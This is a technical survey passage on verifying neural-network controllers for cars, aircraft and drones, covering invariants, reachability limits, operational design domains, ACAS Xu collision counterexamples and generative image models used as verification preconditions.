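An invariant derived from physics can include speeds and gaps outside the network's training data, where the network may behave arbitrarily. Teuber and colleagues therefore prove a lemma that restricts every variable to a range. In the cruise-control case, the gap ranges from 0 to 100 and the relative speed from −200 to 200.

The lemma adds a test to the physics model that checks after each step whether all values are still in range, and the proof discards any run that fails. The original safety proof still holds, since removing runs cannot create an unsafe one. The lemma is correct, but it excludes out-of-range states by assuming that they don't occur. The proof does not prevent the car from falling 101 m behind, which happens in ordinary traffic. Beyond 100 m the proof does not constrain the network, which could bring the car back into range too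 fast. With brakes of 5 m/s², any closing speed above 31.6 m/s at 100 m violates the invariant.

A range that limits a controller's inputs needs its own justification. Teuber and colleagues mention the car's physical capabilities as a source of such limits. These can justify a limit on the car's own speed, but not a limit of 100 on the gap. That limit would need another basis, such as a second controller that takes over at longer distances.

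### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, the larger with four layers of 64 neurons. Using their tool N3V, they found that about 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which were shown to cause crashes. They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, it was safe everywhere in range except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They suggest using an emergency braking controller in this region. The region is still excluded, but because the car can reach it, the exclusion depends on that backup.

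They also tried four tools from the 2022 ARCH competition, an annual comparison of closed-loop verifiers, on a small part of the same problem. The best took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second from 0.009% of the states, and the other three returned "unknown". N3V took 124 seconds to prove that the retrained network was safe for unlimited time from all states in range. The comparison is a little unfair, since N3V was given an invariant that people had already worked out, while the other tools had to compute the system's motion.

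The harder test was a collision-avoidance system that issues vertical advisories such as "do not climb" and uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues took a published envelope and invariant for this problem and checked eight of the networks against every intruder in level flight within the input ranges. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

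The two positive results hold only if the intruder flies level, and they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". Without the level-flight condition, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. Showing that each network is safe also doesn't show that the whole system is safe, because each new advisory determines which network the aircraft uses next.

These networks were still unsafe with the invariant, but every counterexample is a state from which the envelope allowed a safe action, so none of the failures can be dismissed as unavoidable.

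### What can make an impossible state possible

A forward reachable set is specific to one network. If engineers retrain the braking network and it then commands half as much deceleration, the car can be doing 40 m/s after one second, which was impossible before. Every exclusion based on the old reachable set is then invalid, even if the new network is better on average. An invariant taken from an envelope still holds after retraining, because the physics proof does not depend on the network. Engineers only have to rerun the query about the network, which took between 70 and 277 seconds for the retrained cruise-control network, depending on the settings.

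Neither kind of proof holds if the physical model is wrong. If a wet road cuts the available braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 45 m/s rises from 202.5 to 253 m, and some states that were inside the invariant are now outside it. The cruise-control experiments set the maximum braking to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so those results don't transfer to a real car. One remedy is to prove safety for a range of physical values. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives unlimited-time guarantees for highway driving in which reaction time and braking power may vary within bounds. The bounds then need evidence, but a range for braking power is easier to justify than a single value.

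Small modelling choices can reverse a verification result. In the 2026 ARCH competition, three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can only model controllers that react continuously, and it found that the same network violates the specification. The competition's aircraft benchmark uses smaller networks than those Teuber and colleagues tested. For one initial climb rate, the system is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations and unsafe if the pilot chooses the worst.

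When the controller works from camera images, the model has to include the camera. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a neural network that generates 8-by-16-pixel greyscale runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, along with two variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about this system excludes every state that the aircraft can't reach when the controller receives images from this network. A wet runway at dusk may produce images that the network can't generate with any setting of those two variables.

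Simulation can miss states that the noise bounds allow. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous states came up only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced. An engineer who assumed that states missing from the simulation were unreachable would have excluded these dangerous states from verification.

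The starting set is also an assumption. The cruise-control proof allows the car to start anywhere in the invariant, but on a real road the state can jump outside it. If another car cuts in 20 m ahead while the gap is closing at 20 m/s, stopping takes 40 m, so the system is outside the invariant even though the controller worked correctly. This cannot happen in the proof because the model contains only one car ahead, moving at constant speed. The engineer would have to add cut-ins to the model or exclude them on other grounds.

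### What no algorithm can decide

Finding the reachable set is hard in principle as well as in practice. Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every network and every physical system, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the physical system only feeds the network's output back as its next input.

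Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses the loop to simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Their network has three inputs, the current line number and the two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction and outputs the new line number and counters. The loop reaches the last line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough for this construction.

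This problem does not arise when the loop runs for a fixed number of steps, because an engineer can chain that many copies of the network into one larger network and check it with an ordinary verifier. The proof also relies on counters that can grow without limit, but a real controller's numbers have a fixed size. A controller with three 32-bit inputs and outputs has at most 2⁹⁶ states in such a loop, so the question can be decided in principle, though there are too many states to list.

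The theorem also allows proofs about particular systems. It rules out a tool that always finds a suitable invariant, so people sometimes have to supply one, as VerSAILLE requires. *Vancomycert* (2026) supplies an invariant for a drug-delivery controller and proves it from equations for how the drug behaves in the body.

Schilling and Zimmermann find a weaker positive result for physical systems that a certain kind of automaton can describe, including simple models of cruise control. For these systems, a procedure exists that will eventually confirm that a state is reachable if it is. If the state is unreachable, the procedure may run forever, so an engineer may never get the confirmation needed to exclude it.

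### What current tools manage

Proofs from most automatic tools therefore exclude states only up to a time horizon. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) adds that the tools' performance drops quickly as the system or the horizon grows. In the 2026 ARCH competition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with horizons between 0.4 and 40 seconds. No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Between them, the tools reached a verdict on every benchmark except spacecraft docking and cart-pole.

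Both cases are difficult largely because of over-approximation. The docking benchmark sets a nonlinear limit on the spacecraft's speed, based on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set that the tool CORA computes grows out of control within the 40 seconds. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA verified it from a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume. On a drone benchmark, JuliaReach needed a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. CORA proved the full version in 33 seconds, while a third tool, CROWN-Reach, took almost an hour and had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces.

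When a tool can verify the controller only from a smaller set of starting states, the remaining states are excluded because of the tool's limits. Nothing about the drone makes those states impossible, so the safety argument has to treat them as unverified.

The way a network is trained can make it easier to analyze. The competition includes two networks for steering a robot around an obstacle, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

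In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) follow the system forward from its starting states for most of the time horizon, computing the sets of states it could reach. For the last few steps, they work backward from the unsafe states and compute every state that might lead to them. The system is safe up to the horizon if the forward sets contain no unsafe states and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set.

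FABRIC was tested on a model of a car with 50 time steps, 47 forward and 3 backward. For the largest network, it took 409 seconds to prove that the car avoids the unsafe states, compared with 2,928 seconds for forward analysis alone. Forward analysis also proves in the same run that the car reaches its goal, which FABRIC has to check separately, so FABRIC's overall speedup is two to three times. On the easiest benchmark, the backward steps took more time than they saved. On a six-dimensional model of an aircraft's rotation, FABRIC took up to twice as long as forward analysis to prove both properties.

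## Inputs outside the stated operating conditions

An input is out of specification if it can occur, but only under conditions outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). The ODD lists the conditions under which an automated system is meant to operate. For a car, these typically include road types, speeds, weather and kinds of traffic. A wrong-way driver on a motorway is physically possible, for example, but the maker of the braking car can exclude this case by offering the function only for roads without oncoming traffic.

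An out-of-specification input violates the precondition P just as an infeasible one does, so the proof covers neither. The safety argument has to treat them differently because an out-of-specification input can still occur. If the manual excludes oncoming traffic, the car may still encounter a closing speed of 60 m/s, but the manufacturer promises nothing about what happens then. Somebody still has to keep the car out of that situation, detect it and respond in time, or accept the result.

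An ODD describes the world and a precondition describes numbers, and it is easy to go wrong between the two. "No oncoming traffic" does not give v ≤ 45, because a car doing 60 m/s that comes up behind a stationary queue also closes at 60 m/s. The closing speed is the car's own speed minus the speed of whatever is ahead, counted in the same direction:

v = v_own − v_ahead

If v_own is at most 45 m/s and v_ahead is never negative, then the closing speed v is at most 45 m/s. The operational design domain (ODD) must therefore limit the car's speed to 45 m/s (162 km/h) and exclude roads where anything ahead moves towards the car. A speed limiter can enforce only the limit on the car's speed.

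### Who writes the list

The company that builds the system defines its operating conditions, and regulators and standards bodies specify what the definition must include. The fullest guidance in European aviation is a 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Under this guidance, a company seeking approval must document how people will use the system, the conditions it will operate in, and its limitations and assumptions. The documented scenarios must include degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected.

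EASA uses two lists: the operational domain, which covers the whole system and includes conditions such as weather and geography, and the ODD, which covers only the machine-learning component. The ODD restates the operational domain in the detail that engineers need to collect data, train the network and monitor its inputs. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses "ODD" for the system-level list, so two engineers can use the term for different documents. For the braking car, "nothing ahead moves towards us" would go in EASA's operational domain and "v ≤ 45" in its ODD. EASA wants the applicant to trace the component's parameters back to the system's where they correspond, which is the step that failed above when the top speed was missing.

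ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for road vehicles, provides a format for listing operating conditions, which Werner and colleagues adapt for aircraft. Each row of a table names an attribute, gives its values and marks them as included or excluded. The system can function under every combination of included values. Nobody may operate it under an excluded value, and if it is already running when one occurs, it has to be switched off.

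Marking a row "excluded" therefore creates a duty that a disclaimer in a manual does not. This duty is hard to meet for the braking car. Switching the function off when an oncoming car appears 330 m ahead would not help, since the network wasn't going to brake anyway. A monitor would have to detect much earlier that the car had left its ODD, and some other system would have to do the braking.

The format's weakness is that unlisted attributes are assumed, by convention, to have no effect on the system. The developers have to check that this is true. Leaving road surface off the list for the braking car amounts to claiming that wet roads make no difference, although they lengthen the stopping distance considerably.

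Another difficulty is that a table of separate ranges admits every combination of values within them. EASA's guidance addresses this by having applicants define correlated ranges where appropriate, so that the permitted values of one parameter depend on another. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from data to define the operating conditions for aircraft components, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios.

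None of EASA's machine-learning guidance is binding yet. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produces many learned controllers. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems with no human present. It was open for comment until 12 August. The agency had published its first proposed regulations in November 2025. Comments on those closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

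### Foreseeable situations

A manufacturer could make almost any system look safe by narrowing its stated purpose. European law and car industry standards limit this by requiring developers to consider what people will predictably do.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what the car industry calls the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when no part has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who follow it also have to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while using a system that needs supervision, but deliberate abuse is outside its scope.

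The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such use as well as those of the intended use. If drivers predictably switch on a motorway function on country roads, the provider must assess the risks of that use even if the specification limits the function to motorways.

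The wrong-way driver fits this definition of misuse poorly, because that driver isn't using the braking system. ISO 21448 deals with the case more naturally, as a traffic situation that exposes a weakness in the design.

The Act leaves motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail largely to the laws of each sector, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, and those laws are supposed to take up its requirements. EASA drafted its proposed regulations in response to the Act. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

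A design can omit a foreseeable situation without listing it as an exclusion, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road about 360 feet (110 m) from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth but never classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. The investigators found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

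The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The Board named the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

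Uber had chosen the route, and the car was driving it at night as planned, so it was nominally within its operating conditions. The exclusion was in the prediction software, where the people approving the route had no particular reason to look for it. Pedestrians on that stretch were also easy to foresee, since signs on the central reservation told them to use the crosswalk, and whoever put up the signs must have expected people to cross there.

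### ACAS Xu and its ranges

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose networks are a standard benchmark, has numerical operating ranges, and researchers have tested the whole closed loop against them. Its designers first computed the best advisory for each encounter offline and stored the results in lookup tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), 45 neural networks approximate the tables in about 3 MB.

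The controller takes seven inputs. Five of them go into a network:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder"
- the angle at which the intruder lies from the aircraft's nose
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The remaining two inputs determine which of 45 networks is used. They are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine possible values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, the selected network outputs "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

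In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that aircraft following these advisories never collide under the intended operating conditions. They took those conditions from the ranges used to train the networks. The distance between the aircraft runs from 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km), the aircraft's own speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second (30 to 366 m/s), and the intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200 feet per second. The angles cover the full circle. Beyond 60,760 feet, the system always returns "clear of conflict".

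Like the cruise-control limits, these ranges only record where the network had training examples. They don't show that the controller works everywhere inside them or that they are wide enough for the job.

Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the aircraft also keeps a constant speed, carries out each advisory exactly and immediately, and has perfect sensors. These assumptions weaken any proof, since real intruders turn and real pilots hesitate, but they strengthen a counterexample, because sensor errors or delayed responses can't have caused the failure.

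### Searching backwards from a collision

In this work, a collision means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran traced all such states back to the start of the encounter, whereas FABRIC traces backwards only for its last few steps.

They first changed the system slightly. Before the network runs, a preprocessing step rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so the tool can simply run it on each one and never has to analyse its weights. In the first attempt the grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The collision states fell into 4 blocks of positions, 11 bands of own speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. With five possible last advisories, and two cases for whether the aircraft start at the same altitude,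 that makes

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

partitions to check.

For example, if the last advisory in a partition was a strong right turn, the tool runs the model's equations for a one-second turn in reverse to compute exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. It runs the network on each grid point in that earlier set, once for every possible previous advisory. It drops any point where the network would not have ordered a strong right turn, because that point cannot have led to this collision. It then steps back another second from the remaining points.

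The search of a partition ends in one of two ways. If no points remain, no encounter can end in that partition. If a surviving point lies more than 60,760 feet away, an encounter that began outside the system's range ends in a collision. If no points remain in any partition, the rounded system is safe.

That proof would cover only the system with rounding. A collision in the rounded system might be an artefact of the grid, so Bak and Tran replay each one on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappears, they halve the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that some rounded version is safe or finds a real collision in the original.

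### Collisions inside the stated conditions

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed collisions in the original system. In one, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps the aircraft turning for most of a minute, but the two still come within 309 feet of each other. The fault here is the range limit of 60,760 feet, which is too short for a slow aircraft facing a fast intruder. Bak and Tran suggest extending it so that the turn can start earlier, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

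In the second, worse case, the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, has already cleared the intruder's path. If both had flown straight from their starting positions, they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart. Instead, the network turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other. Evaluations of collision-avoidance systems often compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

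Limiting the intruder's speed didn't remove the problem. Bak and Tran found a collision 159 seconds into an encounter in which the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second and the aircraft at 111. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

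Simulation alone would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 for aircraft converging vertically, drawing the encounters evenly from the whole operating range. At the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With vertical convergence, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters.

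The simulated failures clustered where the aircraft was slow and the intruder was fast. At the same altitude, the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, and no failure had an own speed above 452. The backward search found collisions at higher own speeds, one at 882 feet per second at the same altitude and one at 964 with vertical convergence. An engineer with only the simulation results might have set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second to exclude every failure, and it would not have excluded these two.

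### A minimum speed taken from a proof

Bak and Tran could not prove safety for the full range, but they reasoned that a fast enough aircraft could get out of the way. They restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the grid steps for position and speed. The tool checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found collisions again. After refining the grid, Bak and Tran confirmed one in the original system, at 964.1 feet per second.

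A minimum aircraft speed has some merits as an operating limit. An aircraft can measure its own speed and to some extent choose it, whereas the braking car can't control oncoming traffic. ACAS Xu gives only turn advisories, so in this model the controller can't by itself slow the aircraft below the limit. There is also a physical reason, independent of any particular counterexample, to expect higher speed to help.

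However, hardly any aircraft could comply with a minimum speed of 1,000 feet per second. Airliners cruise at roughly 800, and sound travels at about 970 at their cruising altitudes, so an aircraft that met the minimum there would be supersonic. No aircraft can take off or land at that speed either. The restriction removes 82% of the original speed range, including nearly all the speeds at which an unmanned aircraft would normally fly. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, examines a variant for small drones in which the aircraft's own speed runs from 100 to 472 feet per second, entirely outside the range covered by the proof.

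The value of 1,000 also has no basis in how aircraft fly. The physical argument supports "faster is safer" but not a particular threshold. The threshold is where the proof succeeded, so the precondition was narrowed after the fact, though Bak and Tran present it as a test of their hypothesis and do not propose it as a flight rule. In the collision at 964.1, the aircraft were still 498.5 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation, 1.5 feet inside the limit that defines a collision. A slightly different definition or a retrained network would change where the proof succeeds.

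Low speed alone does not explain the failures. With the aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the same method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. In all four collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the intruder is faster than the aircraft. A limit that tied the two speeds together, using EASA's correlated ranges, might keep many slow but harmless encounters that a flat minimum speed excludes. Bak and Tran restricted only one speed at a time, so their results don't establish such a limit. It would also be harder to comply with, because nobody on board the aircraft controls the intruder's speed.

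If the crew switched the collision-avoidance system off below 1,000 feet per second, the aircraft could still collide with an intruder. People can do without most functions outside their operational design domain (ODD), but collision avoidance is needed wherever the aircraft meets other traffic. The aircraft therefore needs another way to avoid collisions at every speed the ODD excludes.

The proof also doesn't rule out collisions between checks, which Bak and Tran made once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close at 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds, between one check and the next. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Clavière and colleagues cover every instant, but for a much narrower problem in which the aircraft are at the same altitude, their speeds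 are fixed at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the first detection is at 8,000 feet.

The ODD would also have to include the other assumptions behind such a proof, some of which are very demanding. Irfan and colleagues proved the small-drone networks safe with the aircraft at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. With exact turn rates, the aircraft stayed at least 1,000 feet apart. When either aircraft's turn rate could vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it fell to 475 feet, below the required 500, so the proof failed, possibly because of over-approximation. An operator would then have to show through flight tests that the drone turns to within 0.1 degrees per second of each advisory, and also show that intruders, which belong to other people, fly almost perfectly straight. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*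 (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) has since proposed a benchmark that varies such assumptions.

Changing the system may be easier than finding a limit that aircraft can respect. Bak and Tran note that the rounding step could be built into the product, so that a proof about the rounded system would apply to the system that flies. Werner and colleagues describe Safety Net, a hybrid design that combines the networks with other storage so that the compressed tables still give the correct advisories. They also note that giving a learned component a wider ODD than the surrounding system can improve the network's performance. For ACAS Xu, that would mean training on encounters well beyond 60,760 feet.

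## Inputs judged too unlikely

An engineer may exclude an input because it is very unlikely, even though it can occur within the stated operating conditions. For the braking car, the engineer would have to record traffic and show that closing speeds above 45 m/s hardly ever occur. This mostly requires counting, because speed is a single number. Probabilities are much harder to establish for camera images, but verification relies on them most for camera-based controllers.

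### Almost every image is noise

The runway controller that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. If each pixel has 256 possible values, there are 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible images, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Limiting each pixel to an interval doesn't exclude the noise if every pixel is dark in some runway images and bright in others, because the intervals then have to include almost every possible image.

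Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that a proper precondition would have to define all the pixel arrays that look like a runway. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, similarly argue that anyone who could define what a stop sign looks like in pixels could use that definition as the detector instead of a neural network. In 2024, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues still knew of no established way to model the range of images a controller might receive.

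If the precondition admits every image, the counterexamples are usually random noise. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) tested ten properties of a network that steers a drone from images of 200 by 200 pixels. One such property might require that the drone not turn sharply when the network estimates a low risk of collision. An automated search found violations of all ten, but the offending images looked like noise, so they don't show whether the network would violate the properties on a real street.

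The usual alternative is to verify the controller on small changes to known photographs. Katz and colleagues object that this covers pixel noise but misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway. Researchers have therefore trained a second network to represent plausible images and used it as part of the precondition.

### An autoencoder in the specification

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, usually after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It tends to copy images like its training data well and other images badly. Xie and colleagues use the copying error as a test of whether an image is plausible. If g is the autoencoder, d a distance between images and P the original property, the new specification is

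d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Any image that g copies with an error above ε satisfies this automatically.

Xie and colleagues tested the autoencoder condition on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They wanted to verify that whenever the network labels an image as a certain digit, its confidence exceeds a threshold. Without the condition, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one that looked close to the original data. With it, the counterexamples they show are recognisably more like digits. However, the network failed the property at every setting they tried, so they could not prove that it held.

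The condition admits every image that the autoencoder copies well, whether or not a camera could produce it. It can also exclude a genuine photograph because of a single badly copied pixel, since Xie and colleagues measure the error by the worst pixel. One cannot tell from the threshold ε how many genuine images it excludes.

Xie and colleagues also use networks in specifications to recognise objects, as in "if g detects a stop sign, f must slow down". If g fails to detect a sign, the specification doesn't require f to slow down. They therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to miss the same signs.

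### An image generator in front of the controller

Toledo and colleagues put a generative model M in front of the network instead. M turns a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, into an image. The verifier then checks

for all z in Z: Q(f(M(z)))

where Z is a bounded set of latent values. The tool can only consider images that M produces. Toledo and colleagues tried two kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and its second half serves as M. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains M to fool another network that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

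Toledo and colleagues ran seven tools on pictures of clothing, with and without a variational autoencoder (VAE). They judged the counterexamples by how well a larger VAE could reproduce them, and the median similarity between counterexample and reproduction rose from under 0.1 without the first VAE to above 0.6 with it. The verifier nnenum also completed 25 proofs in 100 runs (20 properties, five runs each) with a VAE, where they had expected hardly any without one. But that VAE had only two latent variables, so the proofs cover only the pictures it can generate from two numbers.

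Many of the counterexamples had a higher similarity score than the median genuine test picture, which suggests that the score partly measures how easily a VAE can copy a picture. Still, the improvement is easy to see, and some of the counterexamples are clearly boots or trousers.

The drone results depended heavily on the generative model. For the same drone network, the search found violations of all ten properties with no model, six with a VAE and two with a GAN. Toledo and colleagues suggest that violations which disappear under a model are probably irrelevant, but by that reasoning, using the GAN would mean dismissing violations of at least four properties for which the VAE produced plausible ones. GANs have a reputation for sharp images and poor coverage, and this one produced few recognisable road features, so it may have been unable to generate the scenes in which the drone fails.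 Finding no violation also does not prove that a property holds, and the verifiers could not handle networks of this size.

### Proofs about a taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues used a GAN to prove a closed-loop property. They trained its generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, to produce such images from the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables. The generator and the controller together form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They then followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the runway analysis described earlier, using 16,384 cells of position and heading.

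They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that if the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results hold for every image the generator can produce within the permitted latent range.

The researchers narrowed that range after seeing the first verification results. Each latent variable originally ran from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced images with artefacts near the edges, so they cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8. This keeps 64% of the original square. The artefacts do not belong on a runway, which gave the researchers a reason for the cut independent of the verification results. They also checked that it did not noticeably worsen the generator's coverage of the training images. That check matters because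 an edge region can contain the generator's only versions of some unusual but genuine scenes.

To measure coverage, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. One of their earlier generators did badly because it had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. A proof using that generator would have excluded every view of a dash without anyone having decided to do so.

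Even the better generator rarely reproduces a photograph exactly. Its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a space of 128, and a photograph with a little sensor noise almost certainly lies off that surface. Read strictly, the proof therefore covers almost no real photographs. One remedy is to prove the property for every image within some distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues list combining the generator with pixel noise as future work, along with covering other weather and times of day.

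### Newer generators for vehicles

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) applied a VAE with eight latent variables to images of 80 by 64 pixels from a driving simulator. They grouped the images by steering command, enclosed each group in a region of the latent space, and checked whether the controller's commands for the whole region stayed in the right range. Two controllers passed all five specifications on clean images, and each check took less than a second. When brightness varied from 80% to 120% of the original, the smaller controller failed one specification. The larger failed only when the brightness range widened to between 50% and 150%.

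Their formula groups images by the controller's own output, although they also describe steering labels recorded from the simulator's autopilot. Under this formula, an image of a right-hand bend on which the controller steers left goes into the "left" group, where steering left counts as correct. The check would miss this error, though it could still find errors on images that lie between the samples. The specification therefore comes close to the circular Q ⇒ Q. Grouping by the autopilot's command avoids the problem.

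They also keep only samples within two standard deviations of a group's mean. That range holds 95% of the probability for a single normally distributed variable, but a ball of that radius in eight dimensions holds only 14%. Toledo and colleagues' claim that five standard deviations cover 99.99994% of the distribution has the same problem, because that figure is for one latent variable. Their tools check a cube, limiting each variable separately. At three standard deviations, the limit in their clothing experiment, a cube holds 99.5% of the probability in two dimensions but only about 25% in the 512 dimensions of their drone models.

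Later work has concentrated on better image models. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that has no latent variables and generates exactly one image for each state. This network is easier to analyse, but *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that such a model leaves no variation in the surroundings to bound. The 2026 paper's model keeps that variation and, in both case studies, reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than the GANs, with up to 130 times fewer parameters. The guarantee still applies to the real system only as far as the model is faithful.

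### The most likely fraction of inputs

None of these methods lets an engineer ask directly for, say, the most likely 99% of inputs. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, designed a generative model for this purpose. They start from the probability density p(x), which measures how much probability is concentrated around the input x. For a threshold t, the upper density level set is

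{ x : p(x) > t }

Lowering t makes the set larger. UDL(q) is the level set whose total probability is q, so UDL(0.99) contains the densest 99% of the distribution.

VeriFlow is a flow, an invertible network F that turns latent points into inputs. The latent points follow a simple distribution whose density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The densest region of latent space containing probability q is therefore a ball around the origin, with radius r(q). Abu Zaid and colleagues measure distance by summing the absolute values of the coordinates, so the ball has flat sides that a verifier can describe with linear constraints.

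For the ball to produce the densest inputs, F must preserve the order of densities. The density of an input is the density of its latent point divided by the factor by which F stretches volume there:

p(F(z)) = p_latent(z) / |det J(z)|

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of F's derivatives, and its determinant gives the stretching factor. If this factor is the same everywhere, dividing by it does not change the ordering, and UDL(q) is exactly the image of the ball of radius r(q).

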